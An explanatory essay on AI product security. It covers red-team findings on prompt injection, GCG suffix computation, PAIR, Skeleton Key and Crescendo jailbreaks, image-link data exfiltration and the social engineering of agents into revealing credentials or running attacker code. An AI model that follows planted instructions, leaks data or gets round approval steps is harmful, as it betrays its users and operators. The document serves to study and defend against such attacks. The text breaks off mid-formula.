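# Why simple, low-cost attacks account for most known breaks of AI products

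## How AI products are built and the kinds of attack they face

An AI product consists of a model and the software around it, including the interface, data stores, tools, filters, accounts and hosting. In most current products the model is a large language model (LLM), which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have spent years on mathematical methods for getting past that training. An AI red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of such work at Microsoft, reports that basic techniques often work just as well as the mathematical methods. Much of the reason that products built on advanced models are vulnerable to attacks needing so little skill or money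 is how engineers put the products together.

### An example product

Suppose a company gives each employee an email assistant that reads their mailbox, searches the company's documents, and can write and run short programs, for instance to chart a budget. This design is ordinary. In a presentation for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev sketches the enterprise AI application in much the same way, with a model at the centre connected to email, calculation, documents, databases and the web.

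When an employee asks an AI product what a supplier wrote about the second-quarter budget, conventional code first searches a store of emails and documents for passages that resemble the question. It then pastes the best matches into a prompt, along with the developer's standing instructions and the question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens and returns text. If the text is an answer, the interface displays it, including any links and images. If it is a request to use a tool, such as sending an email or running a program, the code carries out the request and passes the result back to the model for another round.

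The weak point is that single run of tokens. A sentence from a supplier's email reaches the model in the same form as a sentence from the developer, and nothing in the design marks the first as material to read and the second as an instruction. Harang (2024) concluded in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk on a year of testing LLM systems at the chip company NVIDIA, that an attacker is anyone who can get their content into a prompt. For the email assistant, that means anyone who knows an employee's address, anyone who can share a document with the employee that the assistant's search may pick up, and anyone who wrote a web page the assistant opens. Employees, and anyone who has stolen an employee's password, can also type into the chat box directly.

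Data can leave by several routes. The most obvious is the send-email tool, and a program run by the code tool may have its own network connection. Logs are easily overlooked, but they may hold whole prompts, including confidential passages, and may be kept by an outside firm that hosts the model. Images are an even less obvious route. When an answer contains an image, the browser fetches it from the address in the answer. If the model has added data to the end of that address, an attacker who controls the server can read the data in the server's log. Security researchers have known of this trick since mid-2023, and NVIDIA's AI red team was still finding it in products in 2025.

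### Three families of attack

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. In this example, the attacker is an outsider who wants the company's profit forecast. They know one employee's email address and roughly how such assistants work, and they can send email but cannot log in.

One option is a gradient-based attack, which uses a model's internal derivatives to compute an input that produces the output the attacker wants. The outsider would run the computation on a model whose inner workings are public, then paste the resulting string of tokens, which usually looks like gibberish, into an email, hoping it also works on the company's assistant.

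The outsider could instead write a handcrafted prompt, which is attack text or an attack image that a person produces through trial and error. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant of this kind. One successful entry was a friendly note from "Nate", who said he was in trouble with the boss and promised pizza and beer if the reader used "that cool tool" to send a confirmation, which the assistant did.

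Or the outsider may find a conventional bug, meaning a software or configuration fault that doesn't depend on AI, such as wrong permissions or an outdated component. For example, the company may have copied its files into the document store using an account that can read everything, without carrying over the limits on who may see each file. Anyone who gets the most junior employee's password can then get the forecast by asking for it in plain English. NVIDIA's team lists lost permissions among its most common findings. NIST (2025), in its official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, leaves attacks on the platform beneath an AI system to traditional cybersecurity, so a reader who relied on it alone would miss most of this family.

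Real attacks combine methods from different families. For example, some products run code that the model has written without isolating it from the rest of the system. An attacker needs a handcrafted prompt to make the model write malicious code, but the code can do damage because it isn't isolated. A programmer can fix that without changing the model.

Two further terms describe the attacker's goal, whatever the method. A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, as when an employee coaxes the assistant into writing abuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against the interest of the user or operator. For example, an outsider's email might make the assistant forward the forecast, with the employee as the victim. Practitioners disagree about how much jailbreaks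 matter. Harang did not count jailbreaking as a security issue, while Microsoft's red team tests for harmful content as well as data theft.

### How a gradient-based attack works

The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still describes it as a standard benchmark for LLM safety, and *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster variant. GCG adds a 20-token suffix to a request that the model would refuse. The suffix starts as a row of exclamation marks or similar filler, and GCG then improves it as follows.

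1. **Choose a target output.** The attacker picks an opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun its reply this way tends to carry on and comply. The restatement matters, because a suffix that merely changed the subject to something harmless could also produce a "Sure".
2. **Measure the model's error.** With q for the request, x for the suffix and y for the target opening, the error is L(x) = −log p(y | q, x), where p is the probability that the model gives to y. The error falls towards zero as the target opening becomes certain.
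3. **Use derivatives to pick better tokens.** A model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 600,000 single-token changes to a 20-token suffix, too many to test at every step. The gradient of L estimates the effect of all of them in one calculation. GCG keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 candidates.
4. **Test, keep the best, repeat.** The estimates are rough, because swapping a token is a jump and a derivative describes only small movements. GCG therefore draws 512 of the candidates at random, runs the model on each to get its true error, keeps the best one and returns to step 3.

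Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to the model for one suffix of 20 tokens. According to measurements in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), the attack with these settings took nearly two hours on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, and used 72 gigabytes of its memory.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which it achieves its goal. When GCG computed a new suffix for each harmful request, it succeeded on 99% of requests against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models from 2023. Zou and colleagues also summed the error over 25 requests to find a single suffix for all of them. On Llama-2, that suffix worked for 84% of 100 requests that had not been used to find it, so an attacker need not repeat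 the computation every time.

Gradient-based attacks came to text from image recognition, where they are far more dependable because an attacker can change a pixel very slightly, which is impossible with a word. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test defences against the strongest attacks available, but it still calls gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommends other kinds.

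### White-box access, black-box access and transfer

GCG needs white-box access, meaning the attacker must see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and compute gradients from them. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who also see the probabilities behind each output from those who see only the finished text. NIST uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge between white-box and black-box. The outsider who emails the assistant has less access than any of these attackers, because only the employee sees the reply.

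Most companies keep their commercial models' weights secret, so a gradient-based attack on one of these models must be built on a different model and then transfer to the target. In early tests, Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones, counting a success if any of several suffixes worked. They succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Later success rates were lower. Chao and colleagues got 4% against a newer version of GPT-4 with GCG suffixes built on Vicuna. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, got 15% when they moved suffixes from a very small Qwen model to a larger one, and more computation didn't raise that rate. But their GCG runs stopped at 10 steps of 128 candidates, about half a percent of the original budget, and an attacker who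 ran more steps on a better source model might do much better.

All of these tests targeted a model alone. A product adds filters, which can easily catch gibberish. In tests by Chao and colleagues, a filter for text that is improbable as language cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, while their own attack, which writes readable prompts, fell only from 88% to 81%. Neither attack had been adjusted to get past the filter, so an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat, would be a harder test.

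### Simple, cheap, handcrafted and gradient-free

Writers on AI security often use "simple", "cheap", "handcrafted" and "gradient-free" as if they meant the same thing. An attack is simple if it takes little expertise, and cheap if it takes little money, time or computing. It is handcrafted if a person wrote it, and gradient-free if it uses no derivatives of the target model. The best-known jailbreaks, such as the role-play scripts that circulate on forums, have all four properties, but almost all other attacks have only some of them.

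| Attack | Simple to carry out | Cheap | Handcrafted | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play script copied from a forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winning email in the LLMail-Inject contest | Easy to send, hard to find | No | Yes | Yes |
| PAIR, in which one model rewrites prompts to attack another | Needs some programming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning against the target | No | No | No | Yes |
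| Computing a GCG suffix | No | No | No | No |
| Pasting in a GCG suffix that someone else computed | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Handcrafting an attack can take a lot of work. In the first phase of the email contest, people submitted about 371,000 emails, and fewer than 1% were retrieved, got past the defences and made the model use the tool correctly. Teams that beat a set-up had first failed an average of 89 times when the defence was a text classifier, and 506 times when a second LLM judged each email. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded. The contest also had no penalty for failure, whereas an outsider who sent one employee 500 peculiar emails would probably attract attention. An email that works can sometimes be reused on a newer model, though. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on GPT-5, which was released after the contest ended, 22.8% worked unchanged.

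PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues, is by contrast automated and very cheap. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judging model classifies the reply as a jailbreak or not. If it is not, the attacking model writes another prompt based on the whole exchange so far. Against Vicuna, this took 34 seconds and cost about three cents on average. Ehghaghi and colleagues later compared such methods by counting arithmetic operations. To break a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on half of their test requests, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations, PAIR 39 trillion and a set of ready-made templates 23 trillion. The models they tested were small, and none of the three attacks adapted to a defence.

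Nasr and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for prompts that come closer to success. The training uses the attacking model's gradients but not the target's, so the attack works without access to the target's internals, though it can take a great deal of computing. Of the four kinds of attack they use (gradient-based, reinforcement learning, search and human), only the first needs the target's gradients. Evidence that attackers do without those gradients is therefore not enough to show that their attacks are simple or low-cost.

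### Red-team findings, vulnerabilities, incidents and breaches

Claims about what "breaks" AI products rest on four kinds of evidence. One is a red-team finding, a record that authorised testers got an attack to work with whatever time, access and knowledge they had. Another is a disclosed vulnerability, a flaw in a real product that someone has reported and made public, usually after it has been fixed. Both can exist even if no criminal has used the attack.

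The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a yearly survey of security failures, has widely used definitions of the other two terms. An incident is an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach is an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. Verizon's *VERIS Attributes* excludes data that was merely at risk. Of the 22,052 incidents in the survey's 2025 edition, 12,195 were breaches, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. For AI products, it is more useful to define a breach slightly more widely, as any actual compromise by an unauthorised party, because an assistant with tools can do harm by deleting files or sending false emails even if no data leaks.

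EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that one attack can easily fall into more than one category. Copilot is a real product much like the example assistant, and researchers at the company Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak internal data without anyone clicking anything. They worded the email as an ordinary request to a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's injection filter. The email led Copilot to put confidential text into the address of an image, written in a link format that a second filter missed. The interface fetched the image automatically, but it would have refused an unknown server, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams address that it trusted. The attack combined a handcrafted prompt with several gaps in ordinary web software.

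Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call this the first real-world exploit of its kind and describe prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration". By their timeline, Aim Security built the attack in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before publication in June, with no evidence that anyone had used it on a customer. EchoLeak is therefore a disclosed vulnerability, even with Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10, because such scores rate what an attacker could do.

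*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related email attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a Gmail account. The stolen data leaves from the provider's servers, so the victim's own browser and security logs may contain no trace of the theft, and a lack of evidence there doesn't rule out an attack.

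## The red teams' view: simple attacks are enough

The EchoLeak attack needed one carefully worded email and a few gaps in web software. AI red teams at Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA describe getting into products in much the same way during their own tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues state this view most plainly. They drew eight lessons from more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products at Microsoft, and the second is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system".

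### Microsoft's argument

In the Microsoft team's experience, simple attacks often match gradient-based ones and occasionally beat them. This is a weaker claim than saying that simple attacks dominate, since gradient-based methods may still do better in some tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues call those methods powerful, though often "impractical or unnecessary", and they don't say what share of the weaknesses they found came from simple attacks. However, a simple attack that works is enough for an attacker who needs only one way in.

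The red teams give three reasons why gradient-based attacks matter so little in practice. The model is usually one component of a larger system, and the most effective attacks tend to combine several weaknesses in that system. Gradient-based methods also take a lot of computing power, and they typically require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give.

Computing time is the weakest of these reasons. The couple of hours GCG needed against Vicuna would not deter a serious criminal. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle, since suffixes built on one model seldom worked on another in the later tests. But that obstacle mostly disappears if a company builds its product on an open model, because anyone can download the weights. The argument about systems applies whichever model the company uses.

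Two of the team's operations show what it means by basic techniques. In one, the testers wanted to know whether a vision language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text, would help with illegal activities. It usually refused when they typed the request, but often complied when they wrote malicious instructions across the image instead. The developers had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful text in the prompt and done much less about text in images. Anyone with an image editor and permission to send the model a picture could have done the same as the testers. The target was a model, though, so the case doesn't bear on the argument about systems.

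The other operation does. It had three stages, and the testers wrote all the prompts by hand.

1. **Reconnaissance.** The testers wrote prompts in a language that makes up little of a typical model's training data, and got the product to reveal its internal functions, the pieces of code it uses to do its work. Safety training tends to be thinner in such languages.
2. **Injection.** They planted instructions in material that the model would read, and the model wrote a script that called those functions. The weakness here was the model's inability to separate material from instructions.
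3. **Execution.** The script ran and sent out private user data. Here the weakness lay in the surrounding software, which let code written by the model reach private data and gave that data a way out.

GCG would have been little help with this because it needs a target output that the attacker chooses in advance, and the testers only learned what the functions were from the product's output. A computed suffix might have replaced the wording of one prompt, but the attack depended on understanding how the product's parts fitted together.

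For text, Bullwinkel and colleagues also point to two well-known jailbreaks that work on many models. Skeleton Key gets a model to attach a warning to harmful material instead of refusing to write it, and Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. They observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than computed suffixes, and they cite a study of phishing pages as evidence that real attackers keep to simple methods too. They advise other red teams to put simple techniques and attacks on whole systems first, because real adversaries are more likely to try them.

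### Persuasion as a method of attack

Much of this work resembles social engineering, or tricking people into giving up information or access. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, call the resemblance one of the most counterintuitive lessons Google's AI red team has learned. Conventional exploits are usually reproducible, but a model's replies vary, so an attacker can keep probing until the model misbehaves. Many attacks, including prompt injection, "don't require a PhD in CS and Math", and they consider an attacker's mindset the most important asset. Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for Microsoft's AI red team, also speaks of "social engineering and manipulation" in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Westerhoff studied cognitive neuroscience and found it a useful way into AI hacking.

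In the first half of 2026, NVIDIA's red team tested a range of AI agents, which are products in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that simply giving an agent a context in which a malicious request looked legitimate was "remarkably effective". Testers often claimed to be administrators or to be debugging the system, and the agents regularly complied. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of the machine it was running on.

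When a direct request failed, the testers could work up to it, much as in Crescendo. They gave the agent legitimate-looking tasks that were bound to produce errors, pretended to discover that the errors involved a password or key, and persuaded the agent to show it to them. They could also hide the harmful step inside a routine one, such as installing a software package. Coding agents do this often, so the request looks normal, but the testers' package ran their own code during installation.

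Developers had usually tried to prevent this by telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, and some had added a second model to judge its inputs or outputs. NVIDIA found that all three techniques reliably defeat such defences. It also says that the newest models are harder to manipulate, but that nearly all of them can still be subverted "with sufficient time and expertise". The need for time and expertise qualifies the view that simple attacks are enough, and it fits the experience of the contestants in LLMail-Inject.

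Microsoft's team reached similar conclusions after a year of testing agents. According to *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the weakness the team exploited most consistently was the approval step, where a person has to confirm an action before the agent takes it. Testers wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into small steps that did not seem to need review. They also exploited some products where the approval step did not always trigger. The most reliable way into a system was still to plant instructions in outside content. If an agent saves those instructions in its memory, one successful attack can affect many later sessions.

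Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on details of how the product was built, such as the names of its tools. Testers could often get these by asking the agent. Microsoft says such disclosures turn black-box probing into "a white-box exploit path". The term "white-box" is looser here than in research on gradients, because the attacker learns about the tools and instructions around the model but never sees its weights. An attacker can therefore learn a good deal about how a commercial product is built even if its developer keeps the model secret.

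### Weaknesses outside the model

In Google's first report on AI red teaming, *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) expected most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats. For example, a company that wanted a competitor's model could send a phishing email to one of the competitor's engineers, move through the network and copy the file. Fabian and Crisp wrote that such thefts were already happening. Their forecast fits the idea that attackers break AI products through conventional bugs and stolen accounts, but it has little bearing on handwritten prompts, which they treated as one of AI's new risks.

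In 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote from experience that the "vast majority" of AI security issues appear only after a company builds the model into a product and gives it the ability to act. They consider a model on its own an unattractive target, unless the attacker wants to steal the weights.

The product around a model can matter more to security than the model itself. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a test by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, of a banking chatbot that was close to release. The testers found an exposed interface that accepted database commands hidden in ordinary input, a decades-old type of flaw called SQL injection, and used it to take control of the database server. The user's side of the application also sent the chat history back to the server in a form that was easy to edit, so the testers inserted false messages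 labelled as coming from the system. The model treated these as genuine and bypassed its instructions, which let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts.

The testers could already write in the developer's name, so no mathematical attack could have improved on this. The fix is also conventional. The server can check a cryptographic signature on the history before passing it to the model, and discard any system message that comes from a user.

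Sometimes a defence leaks the information it is meant to protect. In the 2024 talk, Harang described an assistant that blocks any mention of a secret project. An attacker with only chat access can confirm the project's name in a few guesses. The assistant says it has found nothing when asked about "project c" and then "project cass", but when asked about "project cassiterite" it says it can't discuss that, which confirms the name.

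The summary of Microsoft's 2024 talk *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, which preceded the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, gives traditional security failures "top billing" even though prompt injection "gets all the attention". One of its examples is a set of credentials in the source code of a Copilot product. Another is a simple jailbreak that could have deleted tables from a live database. The paper adds the example of a video-processing service with an outdated component. NVIDIA's three most significant findings, which concern unisolated code, document permissions, and leaky links and images, are also faults in the software around the model.

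The Microsoft team's 2026 account puts more weight on planted instructions and weak approval steps. The two rankings are hard to compare because the later one covers only agents and neither includes numbers. Still, the shift suggests that the mix of simple attacks depends heavily on the kind of product a team is testing.

### Where the teams still use gradients

None of the three companies has dismissed gradient-based attacks. Fabian and Crisp listed six kinds of attack they considered most relevant and realistic for real adversaries: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdoors in the model, adversarial examples, poisoned training data and model theft. Adversarial examples, which attackers commonly compute from gradients, are inputs that make a model give a badly wrong answer, such as a photograph of a dog that the model classifies as a cat. Google's 2026 article still includes adversarial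 examples among the attacks its team simulates.

One of the examples in the 2023 report is a social network that uses a model to block unsafe photographs. If an attacker had access to that model, they could use the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image x into

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

where L is the model's error, ∇L(x) says how the error responds to each pixel, and ε is a small number. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction increases the error. The change can be too slight for a person to notice and still alter the model's answer. In this example the attacker has no access, so they compute altered images on a substitute model and try several until one gets through. Fabian and Crisp say that such attacks transfer "reasonably well" between models.

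Microsoft's reasons are much weaker here because the method needs only one gradient calculation, and attackers who lack access can use a substitute model. But the two companies are mostly writing about different systems, since Microsoft's lesson concerns generative products and Google's example is an image classifier.

In Google's report, Fabian and Crisp also warn that attacks on AI systems "quickly become complex", which seems to contradict the simple-attack view. They were explaining why a conventional red team should work with AI specialists. A company needs specialists to rehearse all six kinds of attack, even if most of its real attackers turn out to use stolen passwords. In a single article, Fabian and Rosenblatt credit the red team with the expertise for complex technical attacks and also tell newcomers not to be intimidated.

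NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, describes a gradient-based attack on PaliGemma 2, an open vision language model that generates text. NVIDIA's team showed the model a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, and it correctly answered "stop". The team then altered the pixels a little at a time, using gradients to lower the score for "stop" and raise the score for "go". After four steps "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, but by the eighth step "go" was ahead, and after twenty it led by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure could make the model answer "eject", a word the developer of a driving system would probably never have planned for.

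The attack required access to the complete model and the exact wording of the question. The team also tried confining the changes to a small patch, like a sticker on a real traffic light, but slight differences in position or lighting would probably defeat it. NVIDIA suggests making patches sturdier by moving, rotating and relighting the image while computing them. A computer-use agent, which works from pictures of a screen, may be an easier target because an advertisement on a web page isn't affected by bad light or camera noise.

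Microsoft's testers, by comparison, made a vision language model do what they wanted by writing instructions on the picture. This does not prove that the simple method is better. Their model could read and follow the instructions, whereas the traffic-light attack has to change what the model reports seeing without any visible instruction. An attacker also can't use large written words if people looking at the same picture must notice nothing.

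An attack can also combine computed and handwritten text. Harang cited Phantom, a published attack on products that search a document store. The attacker finds a string of tokens that the search system matches to a chosen topic, adds malicious instructions in plain English, and plants the result among the documents. The string causes the search system to retrieve the document, and the instructions then manipulate the model that reads it.

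Teams that avoid gradients do not necessarily work by hand. Microsoft said in the 2024 talk that PyRIT, its open-source testing tool, had saved close to 160 hours of manual probing, although the part that scored the results frequently broke. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes how the company automatically attacks its own systems to measure their exposure to planted instructions. Microsoft's team has also moved beyond prompts with *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which examines how poisoned training data and poisoned copies of models can hijack coding agents.

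### Whether jailbreaks count as security failures

How often AI products break depends on what counts as a break, and NVIDIA uses a narrower definition than Microsoft. One slide in Harang's 2024 talk called jailbreaking "Still not a security issue", with the proviso "Unless you really squint hard". Harang limited the talk to problems the team had seen in deployed systems, and noted that products built on document search were over-represented because the team saw so many of them.

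Part of the reasoning is about who an attack harms. In the TechTarget interview *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), Harang noted that people who jailbreak a model are only getting the response they wanted. Harang called planted instructions, which harm someone other than the attacker, one of the most challenging attacks, and recommended "old-fashioned application security" against them and insecure plugins.

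NVIDIA has since extended the argument to other attacks on models. Its paper *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* discusses Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the worldwide catalogue of software security flaws. Before a model gets an entry, NVIDIA would ask whether it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether an entry would help users fix that particular model. It thinks both answers are almost always no. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model or a classifier fooled by adversarial pixels is still turning inputs into outputs as its training dictates, and that the fault lies with the application that let the input in or trusted the output. It compares this to SQL injection, where programmers blame the application that passed on the malicious command, not the database. It allows one possible exception, for models deliberately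 poisoned during training.

NVIDIA's rule is sensible for a catalogue meant to get software fixed, but it would badly distort a count of attacks. A tally of entries under that rule would include almost nothing but conventional faults, no matter how many products were broken by handwritten prompts or computed pixels.

The line between jailbreaks and security failures is also hard to draw once a model has tools. When NVIDIA's testers used prompts to get agents to reveal passwords, they were making a model do something its developer wanted it to refuse, which is very close to jailbreaking. The harm came from the agents holding credentials that the testers should never have been able to reach. NVIDIA would call that a failure of access control, while a team with Microsoft's broader remit could record both the failure and the jailbreak. Microsoft also counts harmful content as a finding in its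 own right. Its image-overlay case, in which nobody lost any data, would not appear in NVIDIA's account of security problems.

### Comparing the three companies

All three companies tell developers to test the whole product and say that established controls, such as limits on access, prevent much of the damage. They also agree that an attacker can often succeed without advanced mathematics, but their positions otherwise differ.

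| | Microsoft | Google | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of testing reported | Over 80 operations on more than 100 products | No total | Dozens of applications |
| Simple attacks | Often as good as gradient-based methods, sometimes better | Many attacks need no advanced mathematics | Plain social engineering works very well on agents |
| Gradient-based attacks | Powerful, but often impractical or unnecessary | Adversarial examples are among the attacks it simulates | Shown on an open model; brittle as physical patches |
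| Jailbreaks | Within the team's remit | Within the team's remit, as violations of a model's guardrails | Not a security issue in themselves |

None of them has published a count of its findings by type of attack. Microsoft comes closest, but its totals don't show how many of the 80 operations succeeded through a handwritten prompt, a conventional bug or a gradient-based attack. The 2026 account gives frequencies only in words, such as "very high". A useful count would also include failures, because an attack that worked in 30 products is more reliable if the team tried it on 35 than if it tried it on 100.

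There is also no head-to-head test in which both kinds of attack pursue the same goal against the same finished product, with equal time and money. Ehghaghi and colleagues made a similar comparison of the computing power attacks use, but they tested small models with no product around them. The Microsoft team's claim that basic techniques work just as well is a professional judgement based on a lot of experience, and nobody outside the company can check it.

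The way red teams work probably also biases the evidence towards simple attacks. A team with a deadline has little reason to compute an adversarial suffix after a plain request has worked. Westerhoff says that Microsoft's team tests products before release, so many of its findings come from products whose developers have not yet fixed the obvious faults. Some practitioners define the work as manual. *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, a study by researchers at NVIDIA and three other institutions, identifies manual effort as one of five defining characteristics of LLM red teaming and catalogues 35 techniques, according to NVIDIA. These techniques fall under headings such as rhetoric and fiction.

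Red teams also choose their methods to match what they believe attackers do. Microsoft advises starting with simple techniques for that reason, and Google selects techniques it considers realistic, with help from colleagues who track hackers. The teams' results can show that simple attacks work, but using them as evidence that criminals prefer such attacks would be circular. Google's team has had few real cases to learn from, and as late as March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote of the "fortunate rarity (so far)" of real-world attacks on AI.

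## How ordinary software faults break AI products

In October 2025, NVIDIA's red team named the three faults that had mattered most in its tests. Products ran model-written code without isolating it, document stores had incorrect read or write permissions, and interfaces loaded links and images from a model's answers. An attacker usually has to fool the model as well to exploit these faults. But developers can fix most of them with ordinary programming, and the best fixes work even when the model is easy to fool.

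### Running code that a model has written

Language models are unreliable at calculation, so developers often have the model write a short program and let the product run it. In Python, a single call to a built-in function runs whatever text it receives as code. Developers may add this call for drawing charts and later use it for mathematics, database queries and data analysis.

If the model's program runs inside the product itself, it can reach the product's files, passwords and network connections, so anyone who can influence the prompt may be able to take over the whole application. The attack relies on both an AI weakness, because the model writes the attacker's program, and a conventional bug, because the product runs untrusted text with its own privileges.

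One product in Harang's 2024 talk, which answered questions about a table of data, had several defences against this. It checked that each question was on topic and ran the model's code in a restricted version of Python. A colleague of Harang's beat it with a layered prompt, written by hand, that few people could have produced. The outer layers satisfied the topic check and controlled how the product read the request. The next layer made the model write malicious code, which escaped the restrictions through a permitted library that had its own connection to the operating system. The product also showed users the output of its intermediate steps, which must have made the attack easier to refine.

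Filtering a model's code before running it is a weak fix, because the filter has to block every way of writing a harmful program, and Python allows a great many. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes PandasAI, an open-source library that turns questions about data into Python. PandasAI removed dangerous operations from the model's code, but NVIDIA's testers got around this by calling functions in untrusted libraries that the trusted ones had imported. An outside researcher had publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, the maintainers responded with a fix in July, and by November NVIDIA had found more ways to get past the protections.

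A product can run each program in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no access to the rest of the system, without having to recognise which code is harmful. The PandasAI maintainers eventually provided a sandbox as an extension. In Harang's example, an attacker who gets in has a shell (a command line on the victim's machine) for only 30 seconds, with no external network. Better still, many products can avoid running the model's code at all. They can identify the requested operation from the model's reply and match it to a short list of functions that a programmer has written and approved.

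### Document stores with the wrong permissions

A document store can fail by letting people read too much. NVIDIA commonly sees this happen in three ways:

- The permissions were already wrong in the original system, and the store copies the mistake.
- The product copies the files using an account that can read everything, and the limits on each file are lost.
- Someone loses access to a file, but the store takes time to catch up.

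The bug lies entirely in the access control, since the model is meant to summarise the passages it receives. Even an honest employee could ask about pay and get a colleague's salary. Such a file may have been open to the whole company for years without anyone noticing. As Harang put it, people are "terrible at setting and maintaining permissions", while these products are very good at search. The fix is to carry each user's permissions through to the store and keep them up to date. Harang also recommended removing badly organised sources until someone has cleaned them up, and using the assistant itself to find files that are open by mistake.

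Too many people can also have write access to the store. If it includes email, anyone who knows an employee's address can add to it. NVIDIA's team has shared a malicious Google document with one person, without any notification, to corrupt the answers that person would get. The AI weakness is that the model may follow instructions in the text it retrieves. The open write access is a software design fault, though hardly a bug, because a mailbox is supposed to accept messages from strangers.

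This makes it the hardest to repair of the three faults NVIDIA describes. A company can't stop accepting outside email, so NVIDIA suggests keeping that email in a separate source, or letting employees choose whether to search only their own documents, only their organisation's, or everything. For subjects such as human resources, a company can set up a small collection that few people can edit. These options all make the assistant somewhat less useful.

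### Links and images that leak data

The third fault is the image trick from the example product. A link can leak data in the same way if the user clicks it, and its visible text may give no hint of where it goes. The attack exploits both an AI weakness, since the model writes the address on an attacker's instructions, and a conventional bug, since the interface treats the model's output as a trustworthy web page.

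The usual repair for images is a content security policy, a list of servers from which the browser may load them. For links, the interface can show the full address before opening it, or display it as plain text that the user has to copy. Developers can also strip links and images from the model's answers or turn off such content altogether. Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

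### Faults that bypass the model

Some attacks on AI products exploit ordinary software faults instead of fooling the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft test of a product that used generative AI to process video. The testers scanned the services behind it and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source program for handling video. Playlist files tell a player where to find the pieces of a video. The testers uploaded a malicious one and checked the replies for details of internal resources.

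The flaw was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests for them. The server is inside the company's network, so it can reach systems that an outsider can't. The developers removed the known flaw by updating FFmpeg. They also moved FFmpeg to an isolated environment without network access, which should limit the damage from any future flaw. Any website that accepts videos could have had the same problem and fixed it in the same way.

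The token-length side channel is more closely tied to how language models work. A side channel is a leak through something incidental, such as timing or size. Most chat products send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the user can watch the reply appear. Encryption hides the text, but an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant, so someone watching the network, perhaps on the same café Wi-Fi, can see how long each message is.

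Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that this can be enough to read a reply. In many services, each message contained the whole reply so far, so the length of the newest token was

tᵢ = mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁,

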